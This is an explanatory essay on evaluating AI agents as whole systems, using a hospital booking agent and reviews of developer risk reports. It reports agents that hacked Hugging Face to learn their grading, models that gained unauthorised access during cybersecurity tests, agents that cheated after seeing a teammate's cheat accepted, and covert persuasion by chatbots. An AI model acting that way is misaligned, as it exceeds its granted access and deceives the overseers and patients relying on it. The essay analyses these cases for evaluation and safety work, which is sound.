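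The four questions are connected, because an agent that causes harm on its own has to meet an opportunity, try, succeed and get past the safeguards. Suppose that 1,000 of every million tasks offer an opportunity, the model tries in 2% of these, half of its attempts would succeed, and the safeguards stop 90% of those. The expected number of harms per million tasks is

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1

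An evaluator can measure each of these factors much sooner than the one-in-a-million harm. But each measurement has to come from cases that got through the earlier stages. A permission check that stops 90% of clumsy attempts may stop far fewer of the attempts a capable model would make.

### Safety as a property of systems

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts of a system interact. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The landing legs probably produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, as such legs normally do. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface. Each part worked as its designers intended, so testing each against its own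 specification would have found nothing wrong.

Some engineers evaluate a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, the context includes road layout, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this approach downstream safety. They contrast it with upstream safety, which covers matters such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. People who work on the most advanced AI models usually focus on upstream safety.

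*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) applies the systems view to language models. Its main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Defenses that check the link, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous links, are better placed to stop the attack.

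Disinformation raises the same difficulty. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood could summarise true news stories for someone who then added misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model. Because any model can be misused, they argue that red teams should look for early signs of what attackers can now do instead of asking whether misuse is possible.

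The essay is mainly about misuse, and its claim is narrower than its title. It accepts that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so models should refuse to produce it. It also says that the argument applies to accidents and other failures, though less strongly. The phishing argument depends on the model's lack of context. An agent that reads a company's messages and files has far more context than a chatbot that receives one request, so it might recognise a scam that the chatbot couldn't.

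### Reasons to test the model anyway

In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its use, so a general rule favoring either is unhelpful. The case for working on the model is strongest when many systems use the same model, because its developer can correct a fault once. Otherwise, for example, thousands of hospitals using the model would each have to discover the fault, and most have neither the staff nor the access to do so.

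An evaluation that informs a decision to publish a model's weights has to measure what the model can do with every safeguard removed. A company that runs its own model can filter requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it can't take them back, and anyone can run the model without these safeguards and often train away its refusals too. Defences elsewhere, such as email scanners, still matter, but the developer doesn't control them.

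Regulators can order a recall after a car's first crashes, but measuring outcomes this way is useless if the first bad outcome is a catastrophe. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) objects to policies that treat powerful AI like an ordinary product. Developers' own rules already rely on measurements taken before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High can't be released until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

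In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

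They still think extra money would do more good if companies spent it on control, meaning safeguards that limit what an agent can do even when the model misbehaves, than on making models better behaved. In their view, known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, though more capable agents will need better ones. This reading of the incident is reasonable, but a company has to know what a model can do to decide how strong its controls must be. It therefore still needs capability tests, even though the systems argument limits what they can prove.

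### What a clean record proves

Suppose a vendor reports that its agent has completed 3,000 runs without serious harm. If the true rate of harm is *r* and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 clean runs, the bound is one harm in 1,000. A hospital group that makes 10,000 bookings a day could then have ten serious harms a day without contradicting the vendor's record. To lower the bound to one in a million, the vendor would need 3 million clean runs. The record alone can't rule out a harm rate as high as the bound, but this doesn't mean that harm is likely.

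The vendor may also have fewer independent runs than it thinks. If the 3,000 runs are 100 referrals repeated 30 times each, and the agent handles each referral much the same way every time, the evidence is closer to what 100 independent runs would provide. The bound is then about 3%, or one in 33.

Near misses provide information that a count of harms leaves out. Suppose that in 3,000 bookings the agent gave 30 patients a dangerously low urgency grade, and the clerks corrected all 30. No patient came to harm, but 1% of them avoided it only because a clerk corrected the grade. Clerks who caught all 30 errors could still miss up to about one in ten over the long run. Multiplying 1% by 10% gives an upper bound of one in 1,000, the same as the bound from zero harms in 3,000 bookings, so splitting the record into two parts has not yet improved the bound.

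Component-level evaluation shows a hospital what to test next. If the hospital plants 300 realistic wrong grades among those its agent assigns and the clerks catch them all, the upper bound on the clerks' miss rate falls to about 1%. With an agent error rate of 1%, the bound on harm then falls to roughly one in 10,000. Reaching that bound through end-to-end testing would take 30,000 bookings without a harmful error. The calculation holds only if the clerks treat planted errors as they treat real ones and the agent's error rate stays at 1%.

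A clean record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. A hospital might start with simple referrals and add complicated ones once it trusts the agent, or the vendor might replace the model. The earlier runs are then much weaker evidence about later ones. Attackers are a worse problem for the formula because they don't act at random. A thousand people may fail to make an agent leak records before one succeeds and tells the others how, and the rate of harm can then rise from zero to a high level within days.

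Some harms are so rare, or depend so much on how people use a product, that only monitoring after release will find them. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of covid vaccines. Reports to an American database of adverse events helped reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and led to a warning and changed dosage advice for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17. Weidinger and colleagues want similar databases for AI incidents, with findings that feed back into the tests developers run before release.

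### Harms that nobody records

Monitoring works only if somebody notices the harm. If a hospital detects a quarter of the serious harms its agent causes, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm after *n* runs with no detected harm is 12/*n* instead of 3/*n*. For 3,000 such runs, that is one serious harm in 250 runs. Patients often can't tell that anything went wrong. For example, somebody whose cancer treatment started a month late may never learn that the referral should have been urgent.

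Developers can miss harm even when they have complete records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

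Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This search provides much better evidence than the first, although Claude could share blind spots with the Claude models it was reviewing.

Most of the 481 million transcripts come from runs with no internet connection, in which the model had no opportunity to attack anyone, so four incidents don't imply a risk of less than one in 100 million. In all four, a test environment built by one outside partner was accidentally connected to the internet, and its instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Lilford and colleagues suggest that hospitals count errors per opportunity for error, and here that means dividing by the number of runs with such an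 accidental connection.

Safeguards can also fail without anybody noticing. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier for some chemical and biological risks. A classifier is a program that screens what passes through a model. An evaluator who assumed during those months that this one was working as described would have overestimated the deployed system's protection. Regularly sending harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests through the live product would probably have revealed the gap much sooner.

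### Capability scores and measured misuse

Evaluators often estimate the risk of misuse by using a model's exam score to infer what a person could do with the model's help. Trials with people have shown that this inference can be badly wrong.

Language models outperform experts on several benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners do practical work that could be misused. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading mid-2025 models. Participants worked for eight weeks on a demanding series of laboratory tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

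The models ran without safety classifiers, so a safeguard can't explain the low completion rate. The rate was more likely low because laboratory work needs manual skills and judgement that a written answer doesn't supply, and because beginners often can't get or recognise the right answer. Participants in Bean and colleagues' chatbot study had similar trouble with medical advice.

But these percentages come from only four successes with AI and five without. The ratio of completion rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for hospitals, and the trial had about 77 in each.

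Participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results do not show that the models gave no help. Similarly, in the AI Consult trials, intermediate measures improved, but the final outcome was too rare to show a clear difference.

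The result is also more than a year old. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since written that the company adopted strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Uplift is how much more people can do with a model than without it. Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), measured uplift on written questions and computing tasks. Such studies are faster and include the human user, but they do not test laboratory work, where most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed.

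Persuasion is easier to measure because researchers can ask people their opinions before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI persuaded people more effectively than human experts, including elite debaters. An evaluator might conclude that a chatbot could change the political views of everyone who uses it without their noticing.

Covert persuasion in everyday use may work much less well than an open argument. For example, a single openly persuasive conversation about an economic policy might move opinion by 20 percentage points, while another chatbot that covertly argues against the user's view whenever the policy comes up might move it by only 1 point after two months.

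In this hypothetical case, an evaluator who measured only the single conversation would overestimate the covert campaign's effect twentyfold. The gap could arise because an open conversation is entirely about the policy, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may seldom mention it. Even a persuasive chatbot would then have few opportunities to influence them. A 1-point shift could still matter if one company's chatbot caused it across a whole electorate, and a chatbot that steered conversations towards the policy might cause a larger shift.

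A safeguard outside the model can also reduce the model's effect on users. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants first saw a card that disclosed that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and showed its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues studied, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. A simpler label had little effect. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the card changed only the information given to users and left the chatbot's ability to argue the same.

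Weidinger and colleagues cite a review finding that fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the AI.

### Why METR agreed that risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims that their developers did not intend. The argument draws on the first three safety questions. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would be likely to prevent catastrophic harm from milder misalignment. It considers the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to succeed if misalignment were pervasive.

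Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

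The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review is more a check on Anthropic's reasoning than an independent test of its models. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but the reviewers say that the company required no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

The reason for a low estimate determines how long it will remain valid. Suppose two developers each face a model that tries to cause serious harm, and both have the same chance of seeing it succeed:

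| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the model is capable of completing | 0.1% | 50% |
| Of those, attempts that the safeguards miss | 50% | 0.1% |
| Attempts that succeed | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Attempts that succeed if the next model can complete 50% | 25% | 0.05% |

Developer A's risk rises 500-fold with the next model, even though its safeguards haven't changed. Developer B's risk stays the same if its safeguards work equally well against the new model, but they may not, because a more capable model may also be better at evading them. METR considers Anthropic closer to developer A, so METR's agreement in October is weak evidence about any later, more capable model.

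METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because those models were less capable. Since then, limits on capability have become harder to demonstrate. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the results did not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. A test like this gives some evidence of a limit only when the model fails tasks, because passing a task just shows that the limit is higher. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on the model's weaker performance in open-ended work and on information from Anthropic.

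By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR had much more access for this review, including to extensive non-public data. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

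If developers can rely less and less on limited capability to argue that their systems are safe, they will need stronger evidence about propensity and safeguards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that this evidence exists yet. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good results on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught a model to do well on them.

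### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the booking agent, the top claim might be that the agent delays urgent patients no more often than clerks did without it. That claim could rest on three others: the agent gives a dangerously low grade to at most 1% of patients, clerks catch at least 99% of those grades, and the hospital stops the agent if either figure gets worse. A test on past referrals can support the claim about grades. The claim about clerks needs a test in normal working conditions, and a practice drill can test whether the hospital can stop the agent.

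Setting out the argument in this way shows which claim the conclusion depends on most, as METR's review did for Anthropic's report. It also lets outsiders challenge specific claims. The main weakness is that a safety case can be valid for every danger its writers considered but omit one they didn't. For instance, the booking agent's case doesn't address exposed patient records.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any run that trains their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

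OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes what the company does at each stage. During research, it contains models in sandboxes. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, it also protects against misuse. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI introduced safety cases as part of this process after it paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and was made because a research model had gained limited internet access.

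OpenAI's safeguards include a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An evaluator can check this end to end by giving the order and timing how long the output takes to stop. But the total delay in stopping a problem also includes the time somebody takes to notice it and decide to act, which may be far longer. For example, the fourth incident at Anthropic went unnoticed for about seven months.

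Cotra accepts that outside groups could usefully check safety cases, but worries that plans for auditing are moving faster than the science. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, but this is worth little if nobody knows whether those tests can detect a dangerous model. She would rather developers published more of the underlying evidence so that others can work out better standards.

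### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets separate rules for models and for systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains how developers can meet these duties.

The code requires model-level evaluations for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full capabilities, which includes matching the effort a malicious user might make and the harness and tools the developer expects people to use. Even model-level evaluations must therefore test more than the model alone. In most cases, independent outside evaluators must also take part.

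Developers must also consider how they will release the model, what tools it will have and how people will oversee it. After release, they must monitor it and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's process for these duties to the models it releases and to some internal use, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

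The code binds model developers, who usually can't see what happens inside a hospital. An agent's developer may learn that a harness made a thousand bookings, but not that the clerks stopped reading them or that a patient was treated late. If the hospital halves the time clerks have for each booking, it may greatly increase the risk to patients without changing anything the model's developer evaluated. The Act places other duties, outside the code, on the providers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them.

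## When testing a component is enough

A hospital can't run a trial every time somebody edits its booking agent's instructions. It has to base some decisions on component tests alone, so it needs a way to tell which tests are good enough. American hospital regulators faced the same problem with process measures.

### Four criteria from medicine

Chassin, Loeb and colleagues (2010), in *Accountability Measures*, proposed that regulators use a process measure for accreditation, public reporting or payment only if it meets four criteria:

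1. Strong research, meaning more than one study, shows that the process improves outcomes.
2. The measure accurately captures whether staff carried out the process.
3. Few other steps have to go right between the process and the better outcome.
4. Using the measure has little or no chance of causing unintended harm.

They found that 22 of the 28 measures Medicare shared with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, met these criteria. For example, counting aspirin after a heart attack is a good measure because staff record each dose they give.

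Three of the six failed measures counted advice to stop smoking, and another counted discharge instructions for patients with heart failure. A clinician could satisfy these four measures by ticking a box, so a hospital could raise its score by designing a better form. Good education at discharge keeps heart failure patients out of hospital, but researchers found no relationship between hospitals' scores for discharge instructions and their readmission rates. The fifth measure recorded whether staff had assessed how well the heart pumps, which helps only if the right treatment follows. The sixth was the deadline for giving antibiotics for pneumonia, which led doctors to treat patients who didn't have pneumonia.

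Medicare soon dropped most of the six. In May 2011 it proposed retiring eight measures, including the antibiotic deadline and the three on smoking (Federal Register, 2011). It cited inappropriate antibiotic use as the reason for dropping the deadline. It proposed dropping the smoking measures because nearly all hospitals now scored too high for the measures to distinguish between them. That may be the same weakness Chassin and colleagues saw, since staff can easily tick a box.

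The final rule retired those four, according to *Joint Commission retires 4 out of 6 measures* (2011). Medicare only suspended data collection for the other four, which included the aspirin and beta blocker measures (CMS, *Improving Quality of Care During Inpatient Hospital Stays*, 2011). The discharge instructions measure lasted longer, until Medicare removed it from its pay-for-performance measures for the 2016 fiscal year (CMS, 2013). The Joint Commission now has a stricter tobacco measure, which counts patients who leave hospital with both a referral for counselling and a prescription for medication.

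Care can get worse when regulators stop rewarding a measure. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* examined 31 indicators that British family doctors were no longer paid to meet. A year later, reported quality was typically 10.7 percentage points lower than expected from earlier trends, though some doctors may just have stopped recording what they did. But *Discontinuation of performance-based financing in primary health care* cites a study in which American veterans' hospitals kept their improvements for up to three years. A developer who retires a component test because every version passes should therefore still run it occasionally, which takes few resources.

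An outcome measure isn't necessarily better than a process measure that fails the criteria. In *Holding Providers Accountable for Health Care Outcomes*, Baker and Chassin (2017) proposed similar criteria for outcome measures. For instance, good care must be able to change the outcome within the period measured, and risk adjustment must include the most important risks. Of ten outcome measures, three met all the criteria and five failed at least one, including all four measures of 30-day mortality based on insurance claims.

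### Criteria for agents

Chassin and colleagues' four criteria also apply to agents, but three more are necessary because agents run in very different settings and their parts change often. The table applies all seven to a test of the booking agent's urgency grades.

| Criterion | What the hospital needs to know |
|---|---|
| The behaviour improves the outcome | Whether correcting the grades gets patients treated sooner |
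| The test captures the real behaviour | Whether the agent uses the scan result or only opens it |
| Few steps come between behaviour and outcome | How often a correct grade fails to lead to timely treatment |
| Measuring the behaviour does little harm | Whether rewarding correct grades makes the agent slower or leads it to avoid hard cases |
| The link holds in this kind of deployment | Whether the clinic has urgent slots available |
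| The tested part controls the pathway | Whether clerks and software normally act on the agent's grade |
| The test is up to date | Whether the model, harness or users have changed since the last test |

An agent may open a scan result as a formality and ignore it. To detect this, an evaluator can run the same referral twice, once with a normal result and once with an alarming one. If the grade stays the same when it should change, the agent isn't using the result.

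An evaluator can also test whether the agent's grade controls the pathway by changing the grade in a sandbox and checking whether the booking changes. If clerks regrade every referral, a model that scores better will make little difference to patients.

To decide which behaviours to test, the hospital can map what happens to a patient and ask which steps matter most. Akmaz, Zipfel and colleagues (2019), in *Developing process measures in value-based healthcare*, did this for heart valve operations in a Dutch hospital. They drew the pathway from written protocols, then observed patients' care and corrected the map to match. Staff and patients named 28 important processes, and two doctors chose seven of them. The study collected no data on whether these processes affected outcomes, so they are only candidate measures.

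Observing staff matters because they often work differently from the protocol. A hospital's manual may require clerks to open every referral, but in practice they may read only the agent's summary. *Thoughts on the 4 hour rule and other core measures* (2008) reports that Robert Wachter, a co-author of the four criteria, had already argued that the people who must use a measure should help develop it.

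### Different purposes need different tests

A test that fails some of these criteria can still be useful. The Joint Commission's *Accountability Measures Fact Sheet* recommends that hospitals consider using measures to learn and improve even when those measures are unfit for accountability. How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on how the result will be used.

| Purpose | Evidence that is usually enough |
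|---|---|
| Finding a fault | A component test or a close reading of some runs |
| Choosing a model | The same tasks with each model in the hospital's own harness |
| Approving a launch | Tests of the complete agent, then limited use with real staff and patients |
| Holding a developer to account | Independent tests of what the developer controls |
| Estimating harm to society | Outcomes across many deployments, including for people who never used the agent |

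A test with no proven link to patients' health is acceptable for finding faults, because a false alarm takes up perhaps an hour of an engineer's time. Choosing a model requires more, because the test must rank the candidates correctly, even if its absolute scores are wrong. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) make this distinction for automated scoring in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. If a test overstates every model's accuracy by 10 points, the best model still comes first, but a hospital that requires 90% accuracy before launch could approve a model that is right only 80% of the time.

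Component tests are more useful for ruling out a launch than for approving one. If a model can't read referrals, the hospital can reject it without involving any patients. But a perfect score on reading referrals doesn't show whether clerks will notice the model's other mistakes.

Holding a vendor accountable for outcomes can mean blaming it for a shortage of clinic slots. Using a component test instead avoids this, but it can also mean holding the vendor responsible for too little. If the vendor knows that most hospitals give clerks 15 seconds per booking, it should have to show that its agent is safe under those conditions.

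Estimates of harm to society have to include people who were not part of the test. For example, an agent that grades too many referrals as urgent may help the patients whose referrals it handles but delay others whose doctors book by telephone.

### Acts that are wrong whatever follows

Some behaviour is wrong in itself. If the booking agent tells a patient that there are no earlier slots without checking, or opens a medical record without permission, it has acted wrongly even if the patient gets treated in time and nobody finds out about the record. The evaluator has to judge such acts directly, because an outcome measure would miss them whenever the outcome was good.

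An evaluator can't always tell from the final message whether an agent deceived someone. Suppose the agent tells a patient that an appointment is booked when it isn't. The statement is false but not deceptive if the calendar wrongly returned a confirmation, whereas the agent misled the patient if the calendar returned an error. The evaluator needs the trajectory to see which happened. An attempt to open a forbidden record should also count against the agent even when the permission check blocks it, because the same model may run in another hospital with a weaker check.

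Averages are unsuitable for scoring permission violations. An agent that takes 100 actions, one of them forbidden, scores 99% if the evaluator averages over actions, but zero under all-or-none scoring, where a run passes only if every action is acceptable. *Composite measures of quality of health care* (Kara, Valentin and colleagues, 2022) found that 33% of 145 medical studies used all-or-none scoring and 59% used the share of required steps completed. Only a quarter of the studies explained their choice. According to the paper, all-or-none scoring suits cases where completing some of the steps isn't enough. Respecting permissions is clearly such a case.

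One clear violation in a component test is enough to show that a model will sometimes break the rule. A test with no violations is much weaker evidence that the model will follow the rule once deployed, because its behavior can depend on its surroundings, as it did for the agents that cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The evaluator should therefore include situations in which breaking the rule would finish the task sooner, and keep checking logs after launch.

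Someone who judges acts only by their consequences will object to this. Suppose the agent opens a forbidden record, finds that the patient takes a blood thinner, and warns the clinic before a biopsy. The patient is better off than if the agent had obeyed. A test that fails this run but passes one in which the agent obeys and the patient bleeds seems to rank obedience above patient safety. Another drawback of strict rules is that an agent trained to avoid every possible violation may refuse harmless requests.

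Part of the answer is that the agent couldn't know what was in the record before opening it. A fair comparison covers every occasion when it would open a forbidden record, and on most of them it would expose private information without any benefit. Patients seldom discover the exposure, so the harm wouldn't appear in outcome data. So even an evaluator who cares only about consequences has a good reason to count unauthorised access.

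But by that answer, the objector would have to approve of unauthorised access if it reliably helped patients. Others would reply that patients and the hospital have the right to decide who reads a record, and that the agent wrongs them by overriding their decision even when doing so helps. This seems the better view for an agent in a hospital, because the hospital can change the rule openly, for example by allowing emergency access and having a person review each use. An evaluator can report violations and outcomes separately without settling this dispute, so that good outcomes don't hide the violations.

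### Three decisions about the booking agent

Suppose a trial at the hospital has shown that more accurate urgency grades get patients treated sooner, and that clerks usually act on the agent's grade. The hospital is considering three changes.

The smallest change is a new line in the agent's instructions that tells it to treat unexplained weight loss as urgent. A component test is enough to approve this, along with a short sandbox run to confirm that bookings still go through. The evaluator runs the agent on 500 past referrals, once with the old instructions and once with the new, and compares its grades with those of clinicians. Referrals that don't mention weight loss are worth checking separately, because a new instruction can affect unrelated cases.

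The evaluator should also check how many referrals the agent now grades as urgent. Suppose the clinic receives 200 referrals a week and has 20 urgent slots, enough for 10% of patients. If the new instruction raises the urgent share to 14%, 28 patients will need urgent slots each week, eight more than the clinic has. The earlier trial then no longer applies, even if every grade is correct, and the hospital should add slots or measure waiting times before it adopts the change.

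Replacing the model is riskier, because a new model can behave differently at any step. Component tests are enough to reject it if it grades less accurately or opens forbidden records. To accept it, the hospital should also test the complete agent in a sandbox, read a sample of trajectories, and run the agent in shadow mode on incoming referrals. It also needs to remeasure how many errors the clerks catch, because they have learned to spot the old model's mistakes, and the new model may make mistakes that are fewer but harder to notice.

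If the results are good, the hospital can randomly assign patients to the old or new model while clerks still approve every booking. It should follow a few hundred of the new model's patients to check that correct grades still lead to timely treatment. This is enough evidence for a cautious launch, but a few hundred patients are far too few to detect a small rise in rare harms.

The third proposal is to let the agent book without staff approval. The model doesn't change, so its component scores don't either, but the risk to patients may rise sharply. Suppose the agent gives 1% of patients a dangerously low grade and clerks catch 90% of these errors. At 200 referrals a week, one such error now gets through about every five weeks, but without the clerks two would get through every week. These component measurements are enough to justify refusing the change.

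Before letting the agent book appointments without a clerk's prior approval, the hospital would need a much lower error rate and a test of the whole system working that way. The test is needed because clerks may do useful work that nobody has written down, such as noticing duplicate referrals or telephoning patients who missed their last appointment. The hospital could start with low-risk referrals and randomly assign each to approval before the booking or a check the next day. The next-day check would catch most mistakes before they harmed anyone and show how many the agent had missed. The hospital should also compare attendance and time to treatment in the two groups.

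Serious harm would still be too rare to measure reliably, since even 3,000 bookings without a serious harm would be compatible with a rate of one in 1,000. When outcomes are this rare, *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* suggests that measuring processes and managing risks may protect the public better than measuring outcomes. The hospital should therefore keep checking a random sample of bookings after it ends routine approval. It should also keep enough trained clerks to reverse that decision, because replacing staff who have left would take much longer than the few minutes an engineer needs to restore an old prompt.

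### Calibrating a cheap test with a small outcome study

A hospital can combine an easy-to-run test of many bookings with a small study of what happened to patients. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to combine a language model's scores for many answers with human checks of a few, and the same mathematics works for bookings.

Let *Ŷ* be 1 if a booking passes the cheap test and 0 if it fails. Let *Y* be 1 if the patient gets treated on time and 0 otherwise. The hospital applies the cheap test to all its bookings and follows a random sample of patients to the end. One simple estimate is:

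share treated on time ≈ pass rate among the other bookings − average of (*Ŷ* − *Y*) in the sample

Suppose the hospital follows 500 patients out of 10,000:

| | Treated on time | Treated late |
|---|---|---|
| Booking passed the test | 400 | 40 |
| Booking failed the test | 10 | 50 |

In this sample, 88% of bookings passed and 82% of patients were treated on time, so the test overstates success by 6 points. If 87% of the other 9,500 bookings pass, the corrected estimate is 81%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. Using only the outcomes of the 500 patients would give a margin of 3.4 points. The hospital would have to follow about 720 patients to reach 2.8 points without the booking test.

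A weak test can make the estimate worse. If the hospital used correct booking forms as its test, as in the earlier example, the margin for the same numbers of patients would be 4.6 points, compared with 4.1 if it ignored the forms. Chen and colleagues also describe a version that gives a weak test less weight, which would reduce the margin to about 3.8 points.

All these methods assume the hospital chooses the patients at random. If it follows up only with those who answer the phone, the correction may be wrong for everybody else.

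The correction may also stop working when the agent changes, so Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking it on a small sample for each new version. They tested their method on 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot. With expensive scores for 5% of the sample, it ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time, at about a fourteenth of the cost. The check also detected that the correction was wrong for a deliberately unhelpful version. However, the expensive scores came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows only that a cheap automated judge can predict the scores of a more expensive one. It does not show whether either judge can predict what happens to users.

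For the booking agent, such a check could have exposed the update that improved the forms but slowed every run. The prediction from the forms was 10 points too high, and a sample of 200 patients would reveal an error that large nearly nine times in ten. That would be enough reason for the hospital to stop relying on the forms. The same sample wouldn't reliably show that the update had made patients worse off, because the drop was only 4 points and an estimate from 200 patients has a margin of error of nearly 7. Detecting that drop would take about 2,200 patients per version.

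Each measure also needs its own correction in each setting. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found good support for a simple correction in retail conversations, where automated and human scores correlated above 0.9, but it recommends calibrating each measure separately in each domain. A hospital that has calibrated its test on heart referrals should therefore follow a new sample of patients before using the test for cancer referrals.
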